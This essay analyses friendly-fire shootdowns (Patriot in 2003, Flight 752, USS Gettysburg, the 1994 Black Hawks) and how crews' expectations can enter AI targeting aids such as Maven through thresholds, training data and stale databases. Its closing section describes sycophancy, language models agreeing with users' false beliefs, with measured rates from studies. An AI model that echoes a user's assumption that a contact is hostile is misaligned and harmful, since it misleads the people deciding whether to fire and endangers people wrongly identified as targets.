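The crews had good reason to expect missiles. Riggs was present when intelligence officers told the battalion to expect heavy attacks with chemical warheads in the Karbala Gap. Iraq did fire ballistic missiles during the war, and nine threatened areas that Patriot was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably successfully. By April the system had correctly identified real missiles several times.

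The battalion also had reasons for doubt. In Kuwait, before the invasion, Riggs watched false missile tracks appear on its screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, which builds Patriot, threw open the door of the operations center and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. A battery in Jordan had seen the same problem earlier, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody had told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines.

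On 2 April, according to Riggs's sources, the track looked unlike any earlier false one. The operators may have learned to recognize one kind of false track and then accepted this one because it looked different. The next day the same battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but held fire because they no longer trusted the system.

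Hawley blames too much trust in the machine more than fear of an attack. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center at Fort Bliss, had asked for help with what he saw as an "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot operators. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes the study that followed. For most of the summer and fall of 2004, the team read documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. This is good evidence about how the Army prepared its operators, but weaker evidence about what particular people were thinking on two nights in 2003.

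Hawley traces the trust to the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a computer was unlikely to confuse a warhead with anything else. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, and when the Army first fielded it, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles during the war, and the Army was very pleased with it afterward. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of relying on automatic mode. Over the next decade, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience.

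In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the console. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) attributes both the successes and the shootdowns to the same arrangement, a fully automatic mode with operators watching. Operators who approve every engagement will be right whenever the computer is right, so they learn nothing from a run of real missiles about how to spot a false one.

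The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft.

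A crew that fears a missile attack and a crew that trusts the computer will both fire when the computer shows a missile, so the outcome alone is not enough to tell whether fear or trust led a crew to fire. The Tornado case gives some support to Hawley, because that crew was watching for ballistic missiles yet accepted the computer's report of a different weapon. In the Karbala Gap, the symbol matched what intelligence officers had predicted, so expectation probably played a larger part. No testimony from either crew has been published, so the evidence does not support a firmer conclusion.

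### The airliner on the wrong bearing

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737, took off from Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport shortly after six in the morning on 8 January 2020 with 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in response to the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iranian air-defense crews were expecting the Americans to strike back. A Revolutionary Guards crew operating a Tor-M1, a vehicle with its own radar and short-range missiles, fired twice at the airliner, about half a minute apart, killing everyone aboard. Iran denied responsibility for three days.

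The final report by Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, published in March 2021, traced the sequence back to an alignment error. The crew had moved the vehicle and not reset its north reference correctly, so every direction on the display was wrong by 107 degrees.

A bearing is an angle measured clockwise from north. The launcher's radar measures the angle between a target and a reference line on the vehicle, and the computer treats that line as north. Suppose the line really points 107 degrees to the left of north. Every angle measured from it will then be 107 degrees too large:

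displayed bearing = true bearing + 107 degrees, minus 360 if the total is 360 or more

The Iranian investigators placed the airliner southeast of the launcher, at a true bearing of 143 degrees. The 107-degree error made it appear on the display to the west-southwest, at 143 + 107 = 250 degrees. The airliner was flying northwest, at about 310 degrees, but the same error made it appear to be flying northeast, at about 310 + 107 − 360 = 57 degrees.

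| | Actual | On the display |
|---|---|---|
| Position seen from the launcher | 143 degrees (southeast) | 250 degrees (west-southwest) |
| Course | About 310 degrees (northwest) | About 57 degrees (northeast) |
| Distance, altitude and speed | Correct | Unaffected by the error |

The airliner was approaching the launcher, and a correctly aligned display would have shown that too. The alignment error changed the direction the aircraft seemed to be coming from. It was coming from the direction of an international airport, but it appeared to be flying toward Tehran from the side of the country that faces Iraq, from which an attack was plausible.

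The misalignment does not fully explain the mistake, because it did not affect other evidence. The airliner was climbing through about 8,000 feet at roughly 275 knots, while a cruise missile usually flies low and much faster. The misalignment would also have rotated every other aircraft on the display by the same amount. Other airliners had left the same airport that morning, and comparing the displayed track of one of them with its known route should have revealed the problem.

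The Iranian report also states that the crew tried to report the target to a coordination center, but the message did not get through. The operator received no answer and fired, although the procedures forbade firing without approval. Since IFF could not have cleared an airliner, the link to the center was the crew's best chance of learning what the aircraft was.

### What the operator believed

Almost everything the public knows about the operator's state of mind comes from the Iranian authorities. Three days after the shootdown, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. But the investigators' timeline shows about 45 seconds between the failed report to the coordination center and the first launch. Hajizadeh had reason to present the mistake as one that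 anybody might have made under pressure, and the Iranian state had reason to attribute it to one crew alone.

Canada, which lost 85 citizens and permanent residents, set up its own forensic team. In June 2021 the team reported that it had found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down the airliner, and judged that the operator had probably misidentified it. The two governments broadly agree on this but disagree about who was responsible. The Canadian team blamed recklessness and incompetence among Iran's civil and military authorities, who had kept the airspace open while expecting an attack, and called Iran's official account misleading. The team could not settle the technical question because it had no access to the launcher, the crew or the crash site. Iran is therefore the only source for the misalignment, although the bearings in its report are arithmetically consistent.

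The courts have not agreed on the operator's intentions either. In May 2021 an Ontario judge found, on the balance of probabilities, that the missile attack was intentional. Iran did not defend the case, so nobody argued that the attack was a mistake. In April 2023 a military court in Tehran convicted ten people. It treated the launch as a breach of orders and sentenced the commander of the Tor unit to ten years in prison. Families of the victims rejected the trial as a sham.

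None of the rulings of 2025 decided what the operator had believed. In March the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, decided that it could hear a complaint by Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom against Iran. Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice the next month. Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld a judgment that the airline was liable for full compensation because it had not shown that it had properly assessed the risk of taking off.

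### A rule and a calibration error

Patriot's classification rule was biased toward finding missiles. Its broad criteria would produce the same false alarm whenever a friendly jet with a silent transponder flew a similar descent, but would seldom mistake a missile for a jet. The Tor's alignment error shifted the apparent direction of every target by 107 degrees, with no bias toward finding threats. It matched what the crew feared by coincidence, and on another day it could have made an incoming missile look like traffic from the airport.

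The two faults also require different checks. The Army could have found the problem with Patriot's criteria before the war by running recorded flights of friendly aircraft through the software and counting how many it classified as missiles. The Tor's misalignment arose when the crew moved the vehicle, so a software review would not have found it, but the crew could have by checking the display against a landmark or a scheduled flight.

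The machines also contributed different amounts to the mistaken identifications. Patriot displayed a missile symbol, so its operators needed only to accept it. In the published account of Flight 752, the display gave a false direction and the operator inferred a cruise missile from it, although correct figures for height and speed were available and counted against that inference. Expectation therefore explains more of the Iranian crew's error than of the Patriot operators' error, and it has to explain even more if Iran's account of the misalignment is wrong.

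Better communications may not be enough to prevent these mistakes. The Tornado's attackers and the Iranian crew both had poor contact with their headquarters, but in the F/A-18 case the two batteries and the command post could talk to one another, and they used the link to share reports of the same false missile. They needed the report from the E-3C, which had a different radar and a crew that had followed the jets as friendly aircraft.

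## What happens when the machine gives no identification and the crew supplies one?

In the Patriot shootdowns, the operators accepted the computer's identification of a missile. But on the night of 21 December 2024, the screens aboard the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg labeled two approaching aircraft "unknown", and the crew decided that they were anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. The aircraft were F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was there to protect. The Gettysburg fired a missile at each jet, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The two people in the destroyed jet ejected just in time.

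### A crew that barely knew the plan

Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's investigation. The Navy released the 152-page report, heavily redacted, in December 2025. By then the Houthis had been attacking ships in the region for two years. According to a chart in the investigation, cited by Air Force Times, they tried to engage Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the shootdown.

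The Truman's strike group had been in the Red Sea for about a week. The Gettysburg was in charge of its air defense but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to passages quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A shortage of refueling ships had also cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. According to Air Force Times, one official told the investigators that the group had never had a real chance to learn from training together.

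On 21 December the Truman launched its first strike on Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg had not helped plan it. Members of the watch team in the Gettysburg's combat information center (CIC) did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). About an hour after the launch, Link 16, the data link over which ships and aircraft exchange positions and identities, failed for roughly three hours.

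The Houthis struck back earlier than the crew expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones and had reports of more drones in the air, a US official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

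### How two jets became unknown contacts

Several things went wrong as the jets returned. A new watch team took over in the CIC without knowing that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. One of the cruiser's helicopters was landing, so the crew reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the missile launches. The carrier's radar plane, an E-2D Hawkeye, also had a radar fault. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

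I think the belief that every jet was back on deck did the most damage, because anyone who held it had little reason to ask whether a new contact was a jet. The gap in radar coverage probably made this worse, since a contact that appears suddenly near the carrier looks more like a missile than a contact the crew has followed for an hour does.

The cruiser fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich time, already 22 December in the Red Sea. The first jet was serving as a tanker and had just refueled the second. Its crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned toward them. The second crew saw the explosion, lit their afterburners and considered ejecting. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind their jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

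The crew reasonably believed that an attack was coming. They had just fought one off, and Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reported some confusion over whether that attack had ended. The investigators also thought that fatigue might have contributed.

### What a missing label was worth

The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the IFF were working properly, along with distractions among the watchstanders. This expectation about the equipment mattered because a crew can treat a missing friendly label as evidence of an enemy only if friendly aircraft usually get a label.

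An example with invented numbers shows how much this changes. Suppose that working equipment labels 98 of every 100 friendly jets and never labels a missile as friendly. A missing label is then 50 times as likely for a missile as for a jet. If faults mean that the equipment labels only 40 of every 100 jets, the ratio nearly disappears:

equipment working: 100% ÷ 2% = 50

equipment failing: 100% ÷ 60% = about 1.7

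Suppose also that, before looking at the label, the crew would have given a contact like this a 10 percent chance of being a missile. The missing label raises that chance to about 85 percent if the equipment is working, but only to about 16 percent if it is failing. A crew that did not know about the fault could reason correctly and still greatly overestimate the chance of a missile, even if nobody misread a display as the coordinator on the Vincennes apparently did.

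The Gettysburg's crew had reason to know about the fault, because the IFF had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. It had shown out-of-date replies, failed to display replies in the encrypted Mode 5, and failed to match replies with tracks from the system that pools radar data between ships. But nobody had properly reported these failures up the chain of command, so the watch on duty did not know to discount the missing labels.

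The investigators also criticized people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025). This looks like automation bias, since other evidence was available. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the investigators found "multiple data points" indicating that the aircraft were friendly.

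Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed technical account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in early 2025, before the investigation came out. He explains that a strike group under air attack must destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly", so "unknown" has much the same effect as a threat label. The bias toward finding missiles comes from this standing instruction rather than from the display, whereas with Patriot it came from the system's criteria.

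Eyer also writes that Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any launch and will not fire at an aircraft that answers. If so, the IFF fault removed this safeguard as well as the aircraft's identification. He blames software that held up Mode 5 replies, the positions that aircraft report over Link 16, and reports from the operators who identify radar emissions. The crew would have thought of these as separate checks. If one piece of software could block all three, the crew could learn little more from three missing reports than from one.

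Eyer relied on unnamed sources and plainly sympathizes with ships' captains, so the details need some caution. But a Navy official later confirmed part of his account, telling reporters that the IFF problem was in software and affected ships "across the board", not just the Gettysburg.

### The people who saw friendly aircraft

At 23:25 the strike group's staff lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the color for friendly forces, where others had identified an anti-ship missile. According to Air Force Times, this was the staff's first sign that something was seriously wrong. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the cruiser might be firing on friendly aircraft, but the battle watch captain, who could have halted the engagement, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The investigators found that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear other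 calls to stop.

The simplest explanation for why a lawyer identified the jets better than an air-defense team is that the lawyer's screen showed better information. If it showed the jets in blue while the cruiser's showed them as unknown, the lawyer needed no special insight. People on the carrier also had a reason to expect jets, because the jets were going to land there.

The lawyer's observation also came in the same minute as the first launch, too late to prove that the launch was avoidable. The second missile is a clearer failure. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stepped in to stop it.

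Better displays elsewhere are only part of the explanation. The investigators found that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The watchstanders did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for challenging a mistake firmly enough that the person in charge has to respond.

Eyer describes several people who had evidence that the jet was friendly but did not get it across. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defense radio that the jet was friendly, but did not persist. On the Gettysburg, one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the radar coverage was reduced. When the jet reappeared and the crew took it for an incoming missile, the operator did not stop them. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the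 computer. If Eyer is right, the correct identification had already reached the cruiser's CIC, and a spoken warning might have been enough.

Something similar happened on the Vincennes, where an officer called out "possible COMAIR" and saw the captain raise a hand. In both cases someone supplied the right answer, but nobody was responsible for making sure the captain had dealt with it. Doing so would have been even harder on the Gettysburg, because some of the people with the right answer were on another ship and the two crews had hardly worked together.

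### The finding against the captain

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the "totality of information available" to him. They also wrote that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had limited his options.

These findings are compatible, but the standard is demanding, because information can count as available to a captain when someone in the room has it, even if he never hears it. The investigators answered this objection by finding that, before that night, he had been able to understand and reduce both the equipment faults and his watch team's lack of proficiency. That is a better reason for holding him responsible than the identification itself, which he made with a false picture of the situation and little time.

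Eyer was only partly right in predicting that the Navy would blame one commanding officer for a wider failure. The investigators wrote that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown, and Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk in the strike group. The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, too little forceful backup and poor cohesion. It omits the IFF and Link 16 faults, so a reader of the summary alone would think the crew had misidentified the jets with working equipment.

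Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reported that the Navy relieved him. The Washington Times reported that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not make clear whether the Navy fired him for cause. Navy officials said they had taken action against the people involved but declined to give details.

### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

A better display might have saved the Super Hornets, but an earlier case shows that people can also misidentify an aircraft while looking directly at it. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish staff. An Air Force AWACS radar plane was responsible for controlling both the fighters and the helicopters.

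The fighter pilots believed theirs were the first allied aircraft in the zone that morning. The daily orders required fighters to sweep the zone before anyone else entered, but Army helicopters often went in earlier. Like the observers on the Gettysburg, the pilots thought they knew where all the friendly aircraft were, but they were wrong.

The lead pilot picked up the helicopters on radar and queried their transponders in two modes. The helicopters were sending the Mode 1 code for flights outside the zone because their crews did not know that a different code applied inside it. In the encrypted Mode 4, the pilot saw a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing. A later query brought no valid reply in either mode. The Air Force's accident board, under Major General James Andrus, could not establish why Mode 4 had failed.

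The rules required the pilots to identify the aircraft by eye before firing. The lead pilot flew past at high speed in a narrow valley and reported "Hinds", Soviet-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks carried large fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds. The second pilot made a separate pass and radioed "Tally two", which means only that a pilot can see two aircraft. The lead pilot took this as agreement. Each pilot fired one missile, about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

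This second look was a weak check because the second pilot had received the same briefing, had also got no reply from the transponders and had already heard the word "Hinds". The AWACS crew were in a better position to object because they had tracked the helicopters as friendly earlier that morning. But they had then lost them among the mountains and removed the label from the screen. When the lead pilot reported Hinds, a controller acknowledged the report without questioning it.

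The board identified errors by the pilots and the AWACS crew, along with a failure to integrate the Army's helicopters into the air operation. Its work was controversial, and a congressional committee asked GAO whether the board had met its objectives and whether officials had improperly influenced the disciplinary investigations that followed. GAO interviewed more than 160 people, including victims' relatives and aircrew who were involved. In its 1997 review, GAO broadly accepted how the board had gathered evidence but criticized gaps in the board's report.

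Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organizations, was more interested in why competent people had made errors than in listing them. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he argues that the pilots saw Hinds because the view was ambiguous, they strongly expected any helicopter there to be Iraqi, and they wanted to engage an enemy. This is close to scenario fulfillment, although the pilots, who saw a dark helicopter for a few seconds, had less to go on than the operator on the Vincennes, who had a correct number in front of him.

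Expectation plays a smaller part in Snook's explanation for the AWACS crew. Several officers on the plane shared responsibility for the helicopters, so each could assume that someone else was following them. Snook also describes "practical drift", in which units slowly replace written procedures with local habits that suit their work. The Army's early flights and the wrong transponder code had both become routine and caused no trouble until the day the fighter pilots relied on the written rules.

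Drift explains why the pilots received false information better than it explains why they fired. Two slow helicopters posed no immediate danger to a pair of F-15s. The captain of the Gettysburg had to consider that a missile might hit the carrier if he waited, but the F-15 pilots could have made another pass or asked the AWACS crew directly whether any Black Hawks were in the area. I think expectation, and perhaps the desire Snook describes, better explains why they did neither.

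### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

Two friendly-fire incidents during the 2026 war with Iran look superficially similar, but the public evidence does not yet show what the people who fired believed. In the first, on 2 March local time, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to the US Central Command (CENTCOM) statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

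Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that unnamed people familiar with the episode soon suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, although "air defenses" suggests missiles fired from the ground. It also reported that it was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, but that does not prove that anyone misread a display. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* that in September the Congressional Research Service counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses, but that classification does not explain how the mistake happened.

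Even less is known about the US Air Force F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Two days later, Central Command preliminarily blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026) quotes this assessment in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. The pilot ejected and was rescued in good condition. Central Command said that Iran had launched several drones and missiles at shipping and American forces beforehand. It was still unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly.

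Pitas and Lang (2026) report in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* that Iran's armed forces said another American F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake, while Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency gave a conflicting account. "Incorrect targeting" could mean that a pilot mistook the F-16 for an Iranian aircraft, or that a weapon aimed at something else hit the F-16 instead. Central Command's full investigation is still under way.

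## How does a crew's expectation get into an AI aid?

The screens aboard the Gettysburg gave no identification, so the crew relied on what they expected. But an AI aid can already be biased toward reporting an attack before the crew starts using it. The people who write its rules, choose its training examples or maintain the intelligence records it uses can introduce that bias. If the aid is a language model, the officer on watch can also introduce it by how they word a question.

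### What current aids put on the screen

The best-known American aid is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built and military staffs use mainly to plan strikes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that it combines computer vision with other machine learning and data from many sources. They report that 20 people in an Army corps used it to find targets about as well as a cell of more than 2,000 did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them and work out the fuel and munitions for a strike (Albergotti, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to Foreign Policy In Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

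The public doesn't know how Maven arrives at a suggestion. Press accounts disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, and Albergotti describes it as summarizing documents. If Claude helps choose targets, the wording of a user's question could affect the choice.

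Maven's error rate is not public either. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's AI had made targeting more accurate. In Somalia, the monitoring group Airwars documented at least 25 civilian deaths from alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived and at least 79 in the two years after. But the number of strikes also rose, from 64 to 153, and the US government had designated part of the country an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven arrived. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), so outsiders cannot separate Maven's effect on civilian deaths from the effects of these other changes.

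Aids for warships get less attention. In 2021 the Royal Navy tested two programs, Startle and Sycoiea, aboard HMS Lancaster and HMS Dragon during a missile-defense exercise off Scotland. Startle monitored the air picture and gave sailors alerts and recommendations, while Sycoiea ranked threats and suggested a weapon for each. In its announcement, the Navy stressed that the programs were faster than an experienced operator but gave no false-alarm rate. That rate matters at least as much as speed to a crew trying to determine whether a contact is an airliner.

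Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) surveyed a range of such products, mostly American, in *AI for Military Decision-Making* and acknowledged that they lacked exact information about how each one worked internally. The evidence for how expectations enter these aids therefore comes mostly from older systems, press investigations and laboratory experiments.

### Rules, libraries and thresholds

Designers of an air-defense aid usually start with a threat library, a catalog of the speeds, altitudes and radar emissions of known enemy weapons. The program compares each track with the entries and reports the closest match. If the library has entries for six kinds of missile but none for an airliner with a failed transponder, the program may label the airliner a missile. The best-documented example of an expectation entering an aid this way is Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles,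 which a descending Tornado happened to meet.

A student project at the Naval Postgraduate School shows how easily a design can start from the assumption of an attack. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) listed enemy threats, worked out how much time each would leave the defenders, and divided that time among the steps from detection to firing. They then simulated how automation could speed up the decisions, with people deciding in the low-stress scenario and the machine taking over fully in the high-stress one. This is a reasonable way to study speed, but a simulation that begins with an incoming threat cannot measure how often the aid would mistake something harmless for one.

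Designers also have to choose a threshold, the estimated chance of attack at which the display changes to "threat". Suppose that they assign one cost to a false alarm and another to a missed attack. The rule with the lowest expected cost is then to show "threat" whenever

chance of attack > cost of false alarm ÷ (cost of false alarm + cost of missed attack)

If the designers count a missed missile and a false alarm as equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If they count a missed missile as 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. That could be sensible for an alarm meant to make people look. However, a contact just above that threshold is 95 percent likely to be harmless, and a crew that already expects an attack may take the symbol as confirmation.

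Crews and commanders can change such settings too. Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to prepare their forces to adjust an aid's software as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) explains that operators of newer target-recognition software define the set of targets and the "kill box", the area in which a weapon may attack them. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, Israel's use of Lavender, a program that helped identify suspected fighters in Gaza, reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

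Adjustable settings make an aid more useful, but they also let an intelligence warning influence a decision through the aid as well as through the crew. A commander who hears that an attack is likely this weekend may pass the warning on to the crew and also lower the aid's threshold. When the aid then turns a doubtful contact red, the red symbol and the crew's suspicion both come partly from the same warning. A watch officer who comes on duty later may not know that anyone changed the setting.

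### Training data with too many attacks

A machine-learned aid can acquire the same bias from the share of attacks in its training data, without anyone choosing a threshold. Real combat data is scarce, so engineers may fill the gap with recordings of exercises, where attacks are common because the crews are there to practice against them. Engineers may also add attacks on purpose, because a program trained on only a handful of attacks among thousands of airliners can score well by never reporting an attack.

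Suppose that an aircraft flies toward a ship without answering the radio, and that attackers do this three times as often as airliners. For a classifier that has learned its training data accurately,

odds of attack = 3 × (share of attacks in the data ÷ share of airliners in the data)

The table uses invented shares to show the result for the same aircraft.

| Training data | Share of attacks | Classifier's estimate for this contact |
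|---|---|---|
| Exercise recordings | 50% | 75% |
| Weeks of heavy fighting | 20% | 43% |
| Ordinary traffic | 2% | 6% |

All three classifiers have correctly learned how attackers and airliners behave. They differ only in the rate of attacks built into them. An officer who sees "75 percent" could easily believe that the number describes this aircraft, when it mostly reflects how common attacks were in the exercise.

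Engineers can correct the estimate if they know the true base rate. They divide the estimated odds of an attack by the odds in the training data and multiply by the real odds, which turns 75 percent back into 6 percent if attacks make up 2 percent of the real traffic. But in a crisis nobody knows the real rate. A commander who expects an attack would probably supply a high one, and the correction would then put that expectation back into the estimate.

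The correction also depends on airliners in the training data behaving like those the ship will meet. Probasco and colleagues warn that models based on deep learning, the main method in current AI, tend to fail when conditions differ from those in training. Programs that predicted shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Simulated data can help, but Probasco and colleagues think it works better for missiles and aircraft than for human decisions. A simulator may therefore reproduce a missile's flight well but omit the airline pilot who is too busy talking to air traffic control to hear a warship.

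The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence that training data has caused a mistaken attack is weaker than the evidence that written rules have. None of the shootdown investigations described so far blamed an aid's training data.

### A school in the target database

An aid and its users can also share an expectation because they rely on the same intelligence record. Press investigations describe such a case from the 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported that it killed 157 people, 123 of them children.

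The school stood on land that had once been inside a Revolutionary Guards naval compound. Air Force Times reported that Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school was also active on social media and had its own website.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarizes. Reviewers looked at the building several times over the years, but no one corrected the database.

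According to EconoTimes' summary of a later Bloomberg report, military records still listed the school as a Guards facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, said that some staff at US Central Command had put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes the same investigation similarly.

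If this account is right, a staff officer who checked Maven's recommendation against the target database would have found a match, but it would have shown only that Maven had read the entry correctly. To check the entry itself, the officer would have needed a source independent of the database, such as a recent photograph or the school's website.

Albergotti's sources blamed people instead of AI. They said the compound was probably on a target list that analysts had built over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. This conflicts with Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site, though both accounts trace the error to outdated human intelligence. Bloomberg's version probably deserves more weight because it came six months later, from people who had taken part in the review. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this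 mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This argument is plausible for a program that searches the internet or compares new images with old ones, but not for one that accepts the database entry without checking it.

Senior commanders had bypassed alerts that the intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Haste and misplaced trust therefore both seem to have contributed, and better software would not necessarily have prevented the haste.

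The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October, so these details depend mainly on unnamed officials. The Minab strike shows how a machine's recommendation can repeat information already in its users' files. It is not a case of scenario fulfillment, because it was a planned strike on a fixed site and nobody is known to have misread a correct display.

### Answers that follow the question

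With a language model, the crew's expectation can enter during the engagement itself through sycophancy, the model's tendency to agree with what its user believes or seems to believe, even when the belief is false. Sycophancy arises partly because companies train models on human approval. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the language model until its answers score highly.

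Raters choose answers partly for accuracy and partly because they are pleasant to read, and agreement is pleasant. If raters favor agreement even slightly, the reward model learns to score it higher, and the language model learns to agree more often. Sharma and colleagues found this preference in the comparison data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023).

Approval may not be the only cause. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest that a model may also treat a request for help as a request for supporting examples, or continue the conversation in the direction the user has set. An officer could trigger either response just by calling the aircraft hostile in a question.

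Batista and Griffiths also review several measurements from 2025. Wang and colleagues told models from seven families that the user believed a wrong answer, and the models agreed with it 63.7 percent of the time on average, with rates from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behavior in 58.2 percent of medical and mathematical cases, but models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 percent. The 14.7 percent figure is the better guide to the harm. Companies have since released newer models, so these rates may not apply to systems on sale at the end of 2026.

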